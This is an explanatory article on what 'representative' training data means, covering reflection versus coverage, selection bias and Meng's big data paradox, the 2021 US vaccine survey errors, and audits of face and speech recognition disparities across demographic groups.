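# Representative training data: how it is sampled, labelled and checked for bias

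## What does it mean for training data to be representative?

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning model learns to do a task. Developers rarely have every case the model will later handle, so they work from a sample, which they usually want to be "representative" of the rest. The word has no single agreed meaning. Some people use it for a sample with the same proportions as the population, and others for a sample with enough of every kind of person. A dataset can have one of these properties without the other, so readers learn very little from being told only that it is representative.

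### How a model learns from a sample

In supervised learning, developers give a computer a list of examples with the right answer attached to each. The training procedure adjusts the parameters of a function until its outputs come as close as possible to those answers. Developers then apply the function to inputs that were not on the list. Its behaviour depends mostly on the examples rather than on a programmer's instructions, so it can go wrong on kinds of input that the examples leave out. Even a flawless training procedure finds only the function that best fits the sample, which may differ from the one that would best fit all inputs. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) call this difference estimation error in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper on aircraft, trains and cars. They attribute it to the dataset being only a sample of the possible inputs.

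In the training data for a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, each image has a label, the answer "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The person who assigns it, perhaps a radiologist, is an annotator. Anything else recorded about the image, such as the patient's age and sex, the hospital or the make of scanner, is an attribute. People who share an attribute or a combination of attributes form a group, such as women over 65. The target population is everyone on whom doctors intend to use the model, such as all adults who will have a chest X-ray in one country. The sampling frame is the list or archive from which the developers can draw, which might be the digital records of three university hospitals. Patients of a rural clinic belong to this target population but are outside the frame, so even a careful random sample from the archive will never include them.

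### A word with several meanings

Statisticians were arguing about representative samples long before machine learning. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a "partial investigation" could replace a full count if it reflected the whole in miniature. *The First Controversy*, a history published by Statistics Canada, records that he called this his "representative method" and that some of his colleagues thought it dangerous. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) notes that Kiaer used two procedures. In one, he selected people by arbitrary features such as the first letter of the surname, and the sample was justified because nobody's preferences could affect the choice. In the other, he picked districts to match the country's industries and geography, and relied on enumerators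 to visit the well-off and the poor as well as the middle class. That sample was justified by its resemblance to the country, whatever rule produced it.

The institute endorsed both random and deliberate selection in 1926. Eight years later the statistician Jerzy Neyman helped shift opinion towards random selection, and he formalised stratified sampling, which divides the population into groups and draws at random within each. As Chasalow and Levy read him, Neyman used "representative" to describe the method rather than the sample, so a sample drawn by a sound method may contain a far larger share of one group than the population does. Under today's theory, the statistician need only know each member's chance of selection and correct for it with weights. The older idea still has defenders. *Sample representation in the social sciences*, for example, argues that a representative sample is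 one balanced on all relevant features.

By the late 1970s the word had spread so widely that two statisticians, William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller, wrote four papers on how people used it. They found six uses:

- Bare assertion: praise for the data, with no reason given.
- Absence of selective forces: nothing made some members likelier than others to get in.
- Miniature: the sample has the population's proportions.
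- Typical case: one example stands for its kind.
- Coverage: the sample contains the population's variety, in whatever proportions.
- Reference to a method: the word is a placeholder, and the author goes on to specify the sampling procedure.

Kruskal and Mosteller preferred the placeholder use. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found the same six uses in writing about AI and added two: synthetic data built to imitate a population, and papers with no notion of representativeness. They then reduced these to three measurable concepts. Reflection means that the sample has the same distribution as the target population. Coverage means that the sample includes the population's diversity. In its strictest form, this requires at least one example from every relevant part of the population, and in practice it requires enough examples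 to learn from. "Representatives" are single examples that stand for a group, such as the average member of a cluster. They suit summaries and illustrations better than training sets, because a model trained only on average cases has no unusual ones to learn from.

### Reflection and coverage in numbers

Suppose 90% of a population belongs to group A and 10% to group B, and the budget allows 1,000 examples. A sample that reflects the population would have 900 people from A and 100 from B, while one meant to cover both groups might have 500 from each.

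Suppose a disease affects 10% of A and 30% of B, so that the true rate in the population is 12%. The reflecting sample will contain about 90 cases from A and 30 from B, or 120 in all, which gives the right rate without any adjustment. The covering sample will contain about 50 and 150, which suggests a rate of 20%. A statistician can correct this to 12% by giving A's rate a weight of nine tenths and B's a weight of one tenth, but only if they know the groups' true shares of the population.

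Reflection is therefore the natural choice for estimating a population rate, but a larger sample of B is better for learning about B itself. With 100 people from B, the standard error of B's disease rate is about 4.6 percentage points. With 500 it falls to about 2, while the standard error for A rises only from 1 to 1.3. There is a similar reason to collect more examples of B when training a model meant to perform well for everyone. The model then has five times as many examples of B to learn from and still has 500 of A, though how much this helps depends on the task and the model.

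Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested both kinds of sample by fitting linear regressions to US census survey data on 195,665 working Californians, to predict the logarithm of their income. In each round they kept a fifth of the records for testing and drew samples of 31,306 from the rest. One sample reflected the state's mix of age, sex and race. Another aimed at coverage by giving people with unusual combinations of attributes a higher chance of selection. On Californian test data, the reflecting sample did almost as well as the full training set, with a mean squared error of 0.7915 against 0.7912. The covering sample had roughly 5% more error, at 0.8321. A different coverage method, which selects for sets of dissimilar people, raised the error much less, to 0.7989.

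The order reversed outside California. The model from the covering sample had the lower average error, by about 4%, and did better in 41 of the 50 other places tested (the remaining states and Puerto Rico). It also treated White people and Native Americans (62.2% and 0.9% of the Californian records) more alike. The gap in the distribution of predicted incomes shrank from 0.24 to 0.16, where 0 is no gap. But similar predictions don't necessarily mean a fairer model, because actual incomes differ between the groups, and predictions can also become more similar when the model is less precise about both. A second measure, which takes true income into account, also improved, from 0.0017 to 0.0010, though both values are tiny. Linear regression may also exaggerate the conflict, since it fits one set of slopes to everybody and so forces a compromise between groups that a more flexible model might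 avoid.

### How dataset papers use the word

The same study reviews the papers that introduced new datasets at two large AI conferences in 2021. It covers 108 from the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference, and 32 from ICCV, a computer-vision conference. It records every notion of representativeness that each paper used, so one paper can count several times.

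| Notion | NeurIPS 2021 (108 papers) | ICCV 2021 (32 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to a sampling method | 108 (100%) | 30 (94%) |
| Coverage | 66 (61%) | 27 (84%) |
| Selective forces, present or absent | 41 (38%) | 7 (22%) |
| Synthetic imitation | 18 (17%) | 5 (16%) |
| Miniature | 15 (14%) | 10 (31%) |
| Typical case | 14 (13%) | 4 (13%) |
| Bare assertion | 10 (9%) | 2 (6%) |
| No notion | 2 (2%) | 1 (3%) |

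Across both conferences, 93 of the 140 papers appealed to coverage and only 25 to the miniature, which is the sense dictionaries tend to give. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard think a standard documentation form recommended by NeurIPS nudged authors towards coverage, which may explain some of the difference. The form's question about representativeness gives geographic coverage as its example. The papers that mentioned selective forces mostly did so to admit a weakness.

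Twelve papers merely asserted that their data were representative. One described questions drawn from Wikipedia as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information", but no sample of Wikipedia could represent all such information. Twelve in 140 is a small share, though these papers appeared at leading conferences and the NeurIPS ones had to supply documentation. The survey counted how authors described their data, not whether the 93 datasets covered what their authors said they did.

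A smaller review a year later found lower figures. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, read 32 papers from the 2022 NeurIPS dataset track and found that 12.5% made claims about representation and 25% about diversity. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's figures are probably higher because they included implicit uses. If so, most authors have some idea of what their data represent, but few state it.

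### The case against representative samples

Some researchers in epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, deny that representativeness is worth pursuing. *Why representativeness should be avoided* (Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch, 2013) accepts that opinion polls and public-health work may need it, but argues that scientific studies do not. Immunologists who experiment on hamsters, for example, deliberately choose very unusual ones rather than a typical cross-section.

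*Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* (Rothman, 2014) distinguishes statistical from scientific generalisation. Statistical generalisation applies a figure measured in a sample to the population the sample came from. Scientific generalisation arrives at a true statement about how nature works. It requires a sound comparison, which is easier to get when everything except the factor of interest varies as little as possible. Rothman's main example is Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's study of smoking among British doctors. The subjects were all male physicians and differed from smokers at large in class, nationality and much else, but the finding that smoking causes lung cancer held far beyond that group.

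*Nonrepresentative*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, uses the same study to show the argument's limits. It would be unwise to estimate how common lung cancer was in Britain from some 25,000 male doctors. Readers extend the link with smoking to women or factory workers because they understand how smoke damages lungs, rather than because of how the doctors were sampled.

Commentators on the 2013 paper mostly agreed with it. Nohr and Olsen (2013), in *Epidemiologists have debated representativeness for more than 40 years*, call representativeness overrated and offer evidence from the Danish National Birth Cohort. Only about 60% of the women invited took part, yet comparisons between exposed and unexposed participants gave much the same results as in the wider population. This is reassuring about comparisons in one Danish study, but it does not show that estimates of rates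 would be equally accurate. Nohr and Olsen reserve random sampling for studies that estimate how common a disease is. They add that the strength of an association depends on how common the other causes of the disease are in the population, so even a comparison may not hold in other populations.

A later reply is that the argument conflates two aims. Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, distinguish estimating an effect in a given population from understanding how that effect changes with circumstances. Suppose a drug works far better in people with a rare trait. A sample that matches the population's proportions gives the correct average effect but includes too few people with the trait to show why the effect varies. A sample with equal numbers of people with and without the trait shows the variation, but researchers must know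 how common the trait is to get the correct average from it.

Another aim is prediction for named groups, and the example of the doctors does not apply to it easily. A deployed model returns an answer for each person, and its developers want few errors in every group. The smoking result held for people beyond the study because it depended on a biological mechanism that people share. A pattern that a model has learned from three hospitals' X-rays may not hold elsewhere, because it may depend on how those hospitals position their patients.

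Bergman and colleagues give the example of a filter for hate speech in Portuguese, an official language in ten countries. The word "bicha" means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil. A random scrape of social media would be overwhelmingly Brazilian, and a filter that scored well on it could fail in Mozambique without anyone noticing. An overall score can hide such a failure. For example, a model that is right for 95% of group A and 60% of group B scores 91.5% on a test set that is 90% group A and 10% group B. The amount of text needed from each country depends on how differently people there use the language, and may have little to do with its population. Bergman and colleagues discuss test data, but the same reasoning applies to training data.

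The disagreement is narrower than the title of the 2013 paper suggests. Rothman also writes that when an effect may differ by age or ethnic group, researchers should recruit people evenly across the range, and that a sample in the population's proportions would be less useful. In the terms used here, he rejects reflection and recommends coverage. Developers can therefore use his argument to justify departing from population shares, but not to justify leaving out groups on whom they will use the model.

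### Representative of whom, for what, and in which respects

Rudolph, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *What does it mean to be "representative"?*, define a study as representative if its results generalise to a well-defined target population, so anyone who calls a study representative has to name that population. One of the NeurIPS datasets, for example, contains brain signals recorded from volunteers at Tufts University. Its makers reported that the volunteers broadly matched the student body in age, race and gender. In the same paper, they warned that the data were limited in whom they represent, because the volunteers were of student age and the campus was largely white and Asian. Both statements are true because the first is about Tufts students and the second is about people in general.

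A sample also represents a population only at a particular time. Nohr and Olsen mention a planned American study of how conditions before birth affect adult disease. By the time it could give results, its carefully selected sample would represent women who were pregnant more than 20 years earlier.

Someone has to choose which attributes to represent, and that choice can exclude people. Chasalow and Levy describe *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Robert and Helen Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life. They also wanted a homogeneous, native-born population, which they admitted was unusual in an industrial city, and they left Muncie's growing Black population out of their results. Many readers took the book as a description of the whole country.

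No sample can match the population on every attribute at once, so such choices are unavoidable. Even a few attributes divide a sample into very small groups. The reflecting sample above has 100 members of group B, about 50 of them women. If one in six of those women is over 65, that leaves about eight, and if one in five of the eight lives in the countryside, that leaves fewer than two. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of people in the sample.

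A sample can match its population on each attribute separately and still miss some combinations of attributes. For example, it can be half women and half over 40, like its population, and still contain no women under 40 and no men over 40.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard limited the number of attributes they matched even with census data, which are plentiful by most standards. They matched their reflecting sample on two sexes, nine racial categories and three age bands, which made 54 cells, and stopped there because they feared that further division would leave cells too small to use. Native Americans, at 0.9%, would make up about 280 of the 31,306 people in such a sample, or about 47 for each combination of sex and age band. Dividing them by education or place of birth as well would make the groups smaller still. They report a similar limit in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.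 In 2020, researchers trying to balance the people shown in it could balance only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few pictures.

One approach is to shorten the list of attributes on which a sample must match the population. Sikorski and colleagues propose that a sample is representative with respect to the effect of one variable on another if two conditions hold. The same causes must operate in the sample and the population, and the other direct causes of the outcome, or of any step on the way to it, must be equally common in both. A drug trial's patients would then have to match the population on whatever else affects recovery, but could differ from it in every other way. However, the proposal requires knowing the causes, and it concerns causal effects rather than predictions. A model that predicts pneumonia can use the make of a scanner even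 though the scanner doesn't cause the disease, so its developers have to consider more attributes that might matter, and these are harder to list in advance.

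## Why can a very large dataset still be unrepresentative?

Collecting more examples reduces chance error, the variation between one random draw and the next, but it does not reduce selection bias, which arises when some members of the population are more likely than others to enter the data. Statisticians control selection bias through probability sampling, in which members are chosen at random and each has a known chance of selection. Developers of machine-learning models more often use convenience samples, meaning whatever records, images or web pages they can get. A convenience sample can grow to millions of examples and still miss the same people.

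### How people drop out

The first losses come from the sampling frame. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Census Bureau sent out invitations to its online Household Pulse survey by text message and email. It had a phone number or an email address for only about 81% of the households on its master list (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, 2021), so the other fifth could not take part.

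A very large dataset can also be unrepresentative because people choose whether to join it. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) reports that UK Biobank, a health database of about 500,000 people, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% joined. Participation was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived, according to the same paper's figures as quoted in *Systemic Inflammation Is Associated With Future Risk of Fatal Infection*. The volunteers were also unusually healthy. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared them with census records for the same ages and areas. It found that 4.4% of volunteers reported poor health, against 9.3% in the census, although the volunteers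 were about three and a half years older on average.

Non-response occurs when people chosen for a sample don't answer, and it can bias a survey even after careful matching. The Cooperative Election Study, a US survey of 60,000 people, matches each adult in a target sample based on census data to the most similar person in the polling firm YouGov's pool. Chooi found in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) that the 2024 survey still had too few Trump voters. Even among respondents with a confirmed record of voting, the unweighted estimates of Trump's share missed the state results by 12 percentage points (root mean square), compared with 7 for Harris. Chooi attributes this to non-response, though some of the bias may have arisen when people joined the pool.

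Developers themselves then remove people, often by excluding incomplete records. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) notes that gaps in data are often associated with socio-economic status, so deleting every row with a gap is rarely neutral. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 common completeness filters on four databases with about 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, requiring at least one recorded diagnosis left 41% of patients, and requiring six years of records left 18%. Sixteen of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white patients. The effect was much smaller in All of Us, a US research programme that recruits heavily from under-represented groups.

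Such filters also favour the sick, who see doctors more often. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that, among 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics, those in poor health had five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest. A hospital dataset can therefore over-represent sick people, who are under-represented in UK Biobank.

Cleaning rules, like the filters applied to web text, remove records that are complete but of poor quality. Peverill, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Data Quality and Bias*, studied brain scans of 11,836 American children aged nine and ten. Head movement creates false signals, so the standard rule drops any child without five minutes of nearly still images. Together with earlier quality checks, it removed about 19% of the children. The odds of exclusion were twice as high for children from households earning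 under $25,000 as for those from households earning $100,000 to $200,000, and 1.8 times as high for Black children as for White children. Adjusting for other characteristics reduced both ratios to about 1.2, and neither remained statistically significant. The adjustment may help to explain why these children are missing, but they are still underrepresented in the scans left for training a model.

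Finally, data go out of date, as with the planned American study of conditions before birth. UK Biobank recruited between 2006 and 2010, so participants who joined at 45 were born in the early 1960s. People who are 45 in 2026 may differ from them in smoking, weight and past treatments.

Unequal measurement is a different problem, in which the data include a group but describe its members less accurately. If the researchers in Peverill and colleagues' study had kept every scan, poorer children would have been included in their proper numbers but with noisier images, and a count of each group would not have revealed the problem. Sometimes the count is unreliable too. The two hospital databases in Acitores Cortina and colleagues' study did not record race for 36% and 60% of patients. Recruiting more people from a group does not make its records more accurate. Labels can also be less accurate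 for some groups.

### How selection bias outweighs size

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng took up a question from an agency: should it trust a survey of 5% of the population more than an administrative dataset covering 80%? The answer depends on how the larger dataset came about. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error:

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

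The first factor, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the dataset (1 if in, 0 if out) and the quantity of interest. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. When people with high values are more likely to be included, ρ is positive and the sample mean is too high. The second factor depends on f, the fraction of the population in the dataset. It falls to zero when everyone is included and grows as f shrinks. The third factor, σ, is the quantity's standard deviation in the population. If everyone had the same value, σ would be zero and one person would be enough to find the mean.

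The difference between the two means equals the covariance between inclusion and the quantity, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. Inclusion is 1 for a fraction f of people and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting this and dividing by f gives the formula. Because the derivation is only algebra, the formula holds however people got into the dataset, as long as the recorded values are correct.

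The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would have the same typical error. The squared error of a random sample of size m averages about σ²/m, if m is a small part of the population. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's expression, ρ² × (1 − f)/f × σ², and solving for m gives:

effective size ≈ f/(1 − f) ÷ ρ²

Suppose 250,000 people out of 250 million answer a yes-or-no question to which half the population would say yes. Then f is 0.001 and σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.005, the effective size is 0.001 divided by 0.000025, or about 40. The error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5, or about 7.9 percentage points, so the survey result is about 57.9% instead of 50%. The usual 95% margin of error for 250,000 people is 0.2 points.

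A correlation of 0.005 looks small mainly because the sample includes only a tiny share of the population. In this example, 0.116% of the people who would say yes took part, compared with 0.084% of those who would say no, so the first group was about 1.4 times as likely to answer. If the number of respondents doubles but that ratio stays the same, the estimate remains 57.9% while the margin of error shrinks, so the wrong answer looks more certain. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

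Under simple random sampling, the correlation in any one draw typically has a magnitude of about 1/√N, where N is the size of the population. For 250 million people that is 0.00006, which gives an effective size of about 250,000, the same as the actual sample size. In a convenience sample, nothing ensures that the correlation shrinks as the population grows. If it stays fixed, the sample's error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with √N. Meng compares random sampling to tasting well-stirred soup, where a spoonful is enough whatever the size of the pot.

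For the agency's 80% dataset, f/(1 − f) is 4, so a correlation of 0.05 would give an effective size of 1,600. A 5% random sample with full response would then be more accurate in any population above 32,000. Nobody can calculate the correlation from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has the same value for inclusion. Estimating it requires an outside benchmark, such as an election result. Chooi used one to estimate the correlation for Trump voters in 2024 at −0.0030 after allowing for turnout, compared with −0.0045 in Meng's analysis of 2016. With all respondents included, the state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but their effective sizes were all between 12 and 22.

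### The vaccine surveys

Bradley and colleagues used official counts of Covid-19 vaccinations to check three online surveys that estimated how many American adults had received a first dose. By mid-May 2021, all three estimates were too high.

| Survey | Responses | Drawn from | Took part when invited | Error, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 1% | 17 points |
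| Household Pulse | About 75,000 a wave | Households with a known phone number or email address | 6–8% | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post | 50% | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. The smallest survey's confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues allowed for errors of 5% and 10% in the official counts, but they could not rule out more serious faults in the reporting.

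Weighting explains only part of the difference. The Facebook survey was weighted by age and gender but not education, and people with no education beyond high school made up 21% of its weighted sample, compared with 39% of adults. The Household Pulse was weighted by education and race and was still off by 14 points. When Bradley and colleagues applied the Facebook survey's cruder weighting variables to one wave of the Axios-Ipsos data, the estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey itself. Recruitment therefore seems to have mattered more, including Axios-Ipsos's effort to give tablets and internet access to people who had neither.

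Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of three other small or medium surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the official figure too. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a Facebook survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by 37 points on average, while a designed survey of about 2,700 was off by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found a median error of 9.8 points across 34 German surveys. Of the 29 that differed significantly from the benchmark, 24 were too high.

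Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, object in *Big data, big problems* that its critics judged it on the wrong task. They accept that it overestimated vaccination, but say they built it to detect local outbreaks and follow trends. A constant bias does little harm to comparisons between places. By early May, the survey's ranking of the states by vaccination rate had a correlation of 0.8 with the official ranking, where 1 means the same order. They estimate from simulations that a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to do as well that summer. They add that some respondents may misreport whether they were vaccinated, an error the formula cannot separate from the effect of selection.

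Bradley and colleagues answer that the bias grew during the spring, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Both sides have a point, because a dataset's effective sample size depends on the question it is used to answer. The same replies can be as informative as a random sample of ten people for estimating the national rate, and as a random sample of thousands for ranking the states.

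### From averages to predictions

Meng's formula is for means, and he describes extending it to other quantities as an open problem. It applies directly to a fixed model's average error on a test set, a number that developers report, because that is the mean of the model's error on each person. Training is different because most predictors are meant to learn how the label depends on the inputs, and a sample with the wrong averages may still show that relationship correctly.

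In late March 2021, the Household Pulse survey estimated that 39% of people with no education beyond high school were vaccinated, compared with 44% of those with some college, 54% of those with a four-year degree and 67% of postgraduates. The survey's raw respondents were unusually well educated, so averaging these rates over them gives about 52%, while averaging over the true mix of education levels among adults gives about 46.5%. A model that predicts vaccination from education would still learn the same four rates from either mix, given enough people at each level.

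Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, give two conditions under which a biased sample can still provide information about the target population. First, among people with the same values of the variables that drive selection, being in the data must be unrelated to features or outcome. Second, every combination of those values found in the population must have some chance of appearing in the data. If the selection variables are among the model's inputs, a sufficiently flexible model can learn the right relation without correction. Otherwise, developers need to know how common those values are in the target population to correct for the bias. Liu and colleagues point out that developers rarely observe everything that drives selection, and give the Epic Sepsis Model as an example. Its makers trained it on data from three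 health systems, hospitals across the US then used it, and critics later faulted it for generalising poorly.

The first condition fails when the label itself affects who enters the dataset. After weighting, the Household Pulse survey matched the population on education and race, so its national vaccination estimate should have been close if its rates within those groups were right. The estimate was 14 points too high, so those rates were probably wrong, whether because vaccinated people were more likely to reply or because some respondents misreported their status. A model trained on those replies would have learned the wrong rates.

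Selection can even reverse the relationship between two variables. People born before 1950 were about five percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census data that van Alten and colleagues used, but about half a point less likely in UK Biobank. This could happen if poor health reduces volunteering more among older people than among younger people. A model trained on the volunteers' data to predict poor health from age alone would predict slightly better health for the older group.

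When the second condition fails, the model has to extrapolate. UK Biobank invited nobody under 40, so its data cannot show whether a pattern holds at age 30. Even when both conditions hold, a model that is too simple can go wrong because it fits best where examples are most plentiful, as happened with the linear regressions on Californian incomes.

The relation may also change after the data are collected. Until early April 2021, only older Americans, health workers and some other groups were eligible for the Covid-19 vaccine. A model trained on perfect records from March would have learned the eligibility rules, which no longer applied a few weeks later. In *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, Chiolero (2026) argues that a finding carries over to another population only if researchers identify and measure whatever modifies it.

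However, biased samples often get the direction of a relation right. *Exploring health in the UK Biobank* cites a comparison with 18 studies that had conventional response rates, in which associations with risk factors had the same direction but differed in strength. Knowing the direction may be enough for a researcher asking whether inactivity is harmful, but a model that estimates a patient's risk must also get the strength right. When van Alten and colleagues weighted UK Biobank to resemble the population it had invited, the death rate of people who took no exercise rose from 1.34 to 2.03 times that of the most active.

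## What happens to a model when a group is under-represented?

Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so a group influences the result in proportion to its share of the examples. Suppose a dataset is 95% group A and 5% group B, and a model is right about 95% of A and 70% of B. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70%, or 93.75%, which is barely below its accuracy for A. Raising B's accuracy from 70% to 90% would add one point to the overall figure, and so would raising A's by just over one point. A change that gained 19 points for B and lost one for A would leave the average unchanged.

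Under-representation hurts the small group most when the model cannot treat the two groups differently. Suppose a model predicts the dose of a drug that each patient needs. Group A makes up 95% of the training data and needs 10 mg on average, while group B makes up 5% and needs 14 mg. If the model cannot tell the groups apart and must predict the same dose for everyone, the dose with the smallest average squared error is the overall mean, 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 14 = 10.2 mg. That is 0.2 mg too much for the average patient in A and 3.8 mg too little for the average patient in B. Training on a hundred times as many patients in the same proportions would not change this dose. Training on equal numbers from each group would change it to 12 mg, which is off by 2 mg for the average patient in either group.

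If the model's inputs include each patient's group, it can learn a separate dose for each group, and A's patients no longer lower B's dose. The only remaining difficulty is the number of B patients in the data. If needs within B have a standard deviation of 5 mg, an average over 50 patients has a standard error of about 0.7 mg, compared with about 0.07 mg for an average over 5,000. B's share could be 5% in both cases, with the 50 coming from a dataset of 1,000 people and the 5,000 from one of 100,000.

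Most models fall between these two cases. The linear regressions on Californian incomes were closer to the first, and a large neural network that can infer the group from an image or a voice is closer to the second.

### Too few examples or too small a share

*Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning* (Zhioua and Binkytė, 2023) distinguishes sample size bias from underrepresentation bias. Sample size bias is the change in the gap between groups caused by training on a small dataset whose groups match the population's proportions. Underrepresentation bias is the change caused by departing from those proportions while keeping the total size the same.

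The researchers measured both biases with five common types of classifier on three datasets, which cover American incomes, reoffending and the Dutch census. To measure sample size bias, they trained 30 models at each training set size, starting from 10 people. To measure underrepresentation bias, they kept the training set at 1,000 people and varied one group's share from under 1% to over 99%.

The gaps between groups shrank as the training set grew and widened as its mix moved away from the population's, especially when one group fell below 2%. Gaps in the false positive rate (how often the model predicts yes when the answer is no) changed a lot when the training set was tiny or lopsided. Gaps in the overall error rate and in AUC barely changed, even at the extremes. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.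 A developer who compares groups only by AUC could therefore miss a difference in false positive rates.

In experiments by Zhioua and Binkytė, adding people from the smaller group usually widened the gap between groups. They took 100 men from the Dutch census and added randomly chosen women, from 2 up to 100. The difference between the sexes grew on every measure except AUC, and it also grew when they kept the women at 100 and added men. This is probably because outcomes in the data already differed by sex. A model trained on only two women has little basis for treating women differently from men, but it can learn the difference from 100. Sex also contributed more to the predictions as the numbers evened out. The gap shrank when they added only women with the favourable outcome, but that changes the share of women in the data who have that outcome.

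One study concludes that collecting more data on a very small group typically amplifies discrimination. But the training sets in its experiment never exceeded 200 people, and a wider gap between the sexes doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes about women. Very small samples also make the gap hard to measure. In a separate test on law students' grades, with fewer than 20 training examples, chance variation was large enough to reverse which sex appeared to be worse off.

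### Faces

The best-known case of unequal performance in commercial products comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three services that label a face as male or female. The test set contained photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with skin types assigned by a dermatologist. The paper reported errors separately for each combination of sex and skin tone, a practice called disaggregated evaluation.

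Microsoft's service was right 93.7% of the time overall, almost the same figure as in the example of groups A and B. It made no errors on lighter-skinned men and was wrong for 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors made by each of the three services.

A re-audit in August 2018 used the same photographs, after all three companies had released new versions.

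| Service | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Gap between worst and best group, 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

Overall error also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not have to accept worse accuracy for one group to improve it for another. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women but made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

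The companies had not described their training data, so neither audit could show that unrepresentative data caused the unequal errors, although many people cite the case as proof. There was circumstantial evidence. In two public collections of faces that researchers used as benchmarks, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru also ruled out poor photographs as an explanation. The South African pictures were consistent in lighting and pose, and Microsoft's service misclassified only darker-skinned women in them. Buolamwini and Gebru added that skin colour might not be the direct cause, because it may correlate with face shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data. IBM and Microsoft credited better data for the improvement, but they did not publish its composition and may also have changed their algorithms.

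The repair also covered only one task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

Darker skin is still scarce in public face datasets. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) reports an audit of widely used datasets on a ten-point scale of skin tone, which found that none had a significant share of the five darkest tones, even those built for testing fairness. The audit used a model to judge skin tone, so the exact shares are uncertain. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) found that dark skin made up about 2% of AffectNet, a large collection of faces labelled by emotion. When they tested a model on it, the share of true cases the model detected differed by up to 11 percentage points between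 skin tones. They also found that a common formula for measuring skin tone from a photograph may hide some of the disparity.

### Voices

Koenecke and colleagues (2020) compared how well five commercial speech recognition systems, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, transcribed Black and white Americans. They used the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a fraction of the words spoken. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes the average rates as 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain it. The researchers traced it to the acoustic model, which interprets the sound, but the speech the companies had used to train that model remained unknown.

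Race was probably not quite the right grouping either, because regional dialect may affect speech recognition errors more. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, point out that Black speakers from Rochester, New York, had error rates comparable to those of white speakers in the same study. A training set with the right share of Black speakers could therefore still leave out the ways of speaking that cause the errors.

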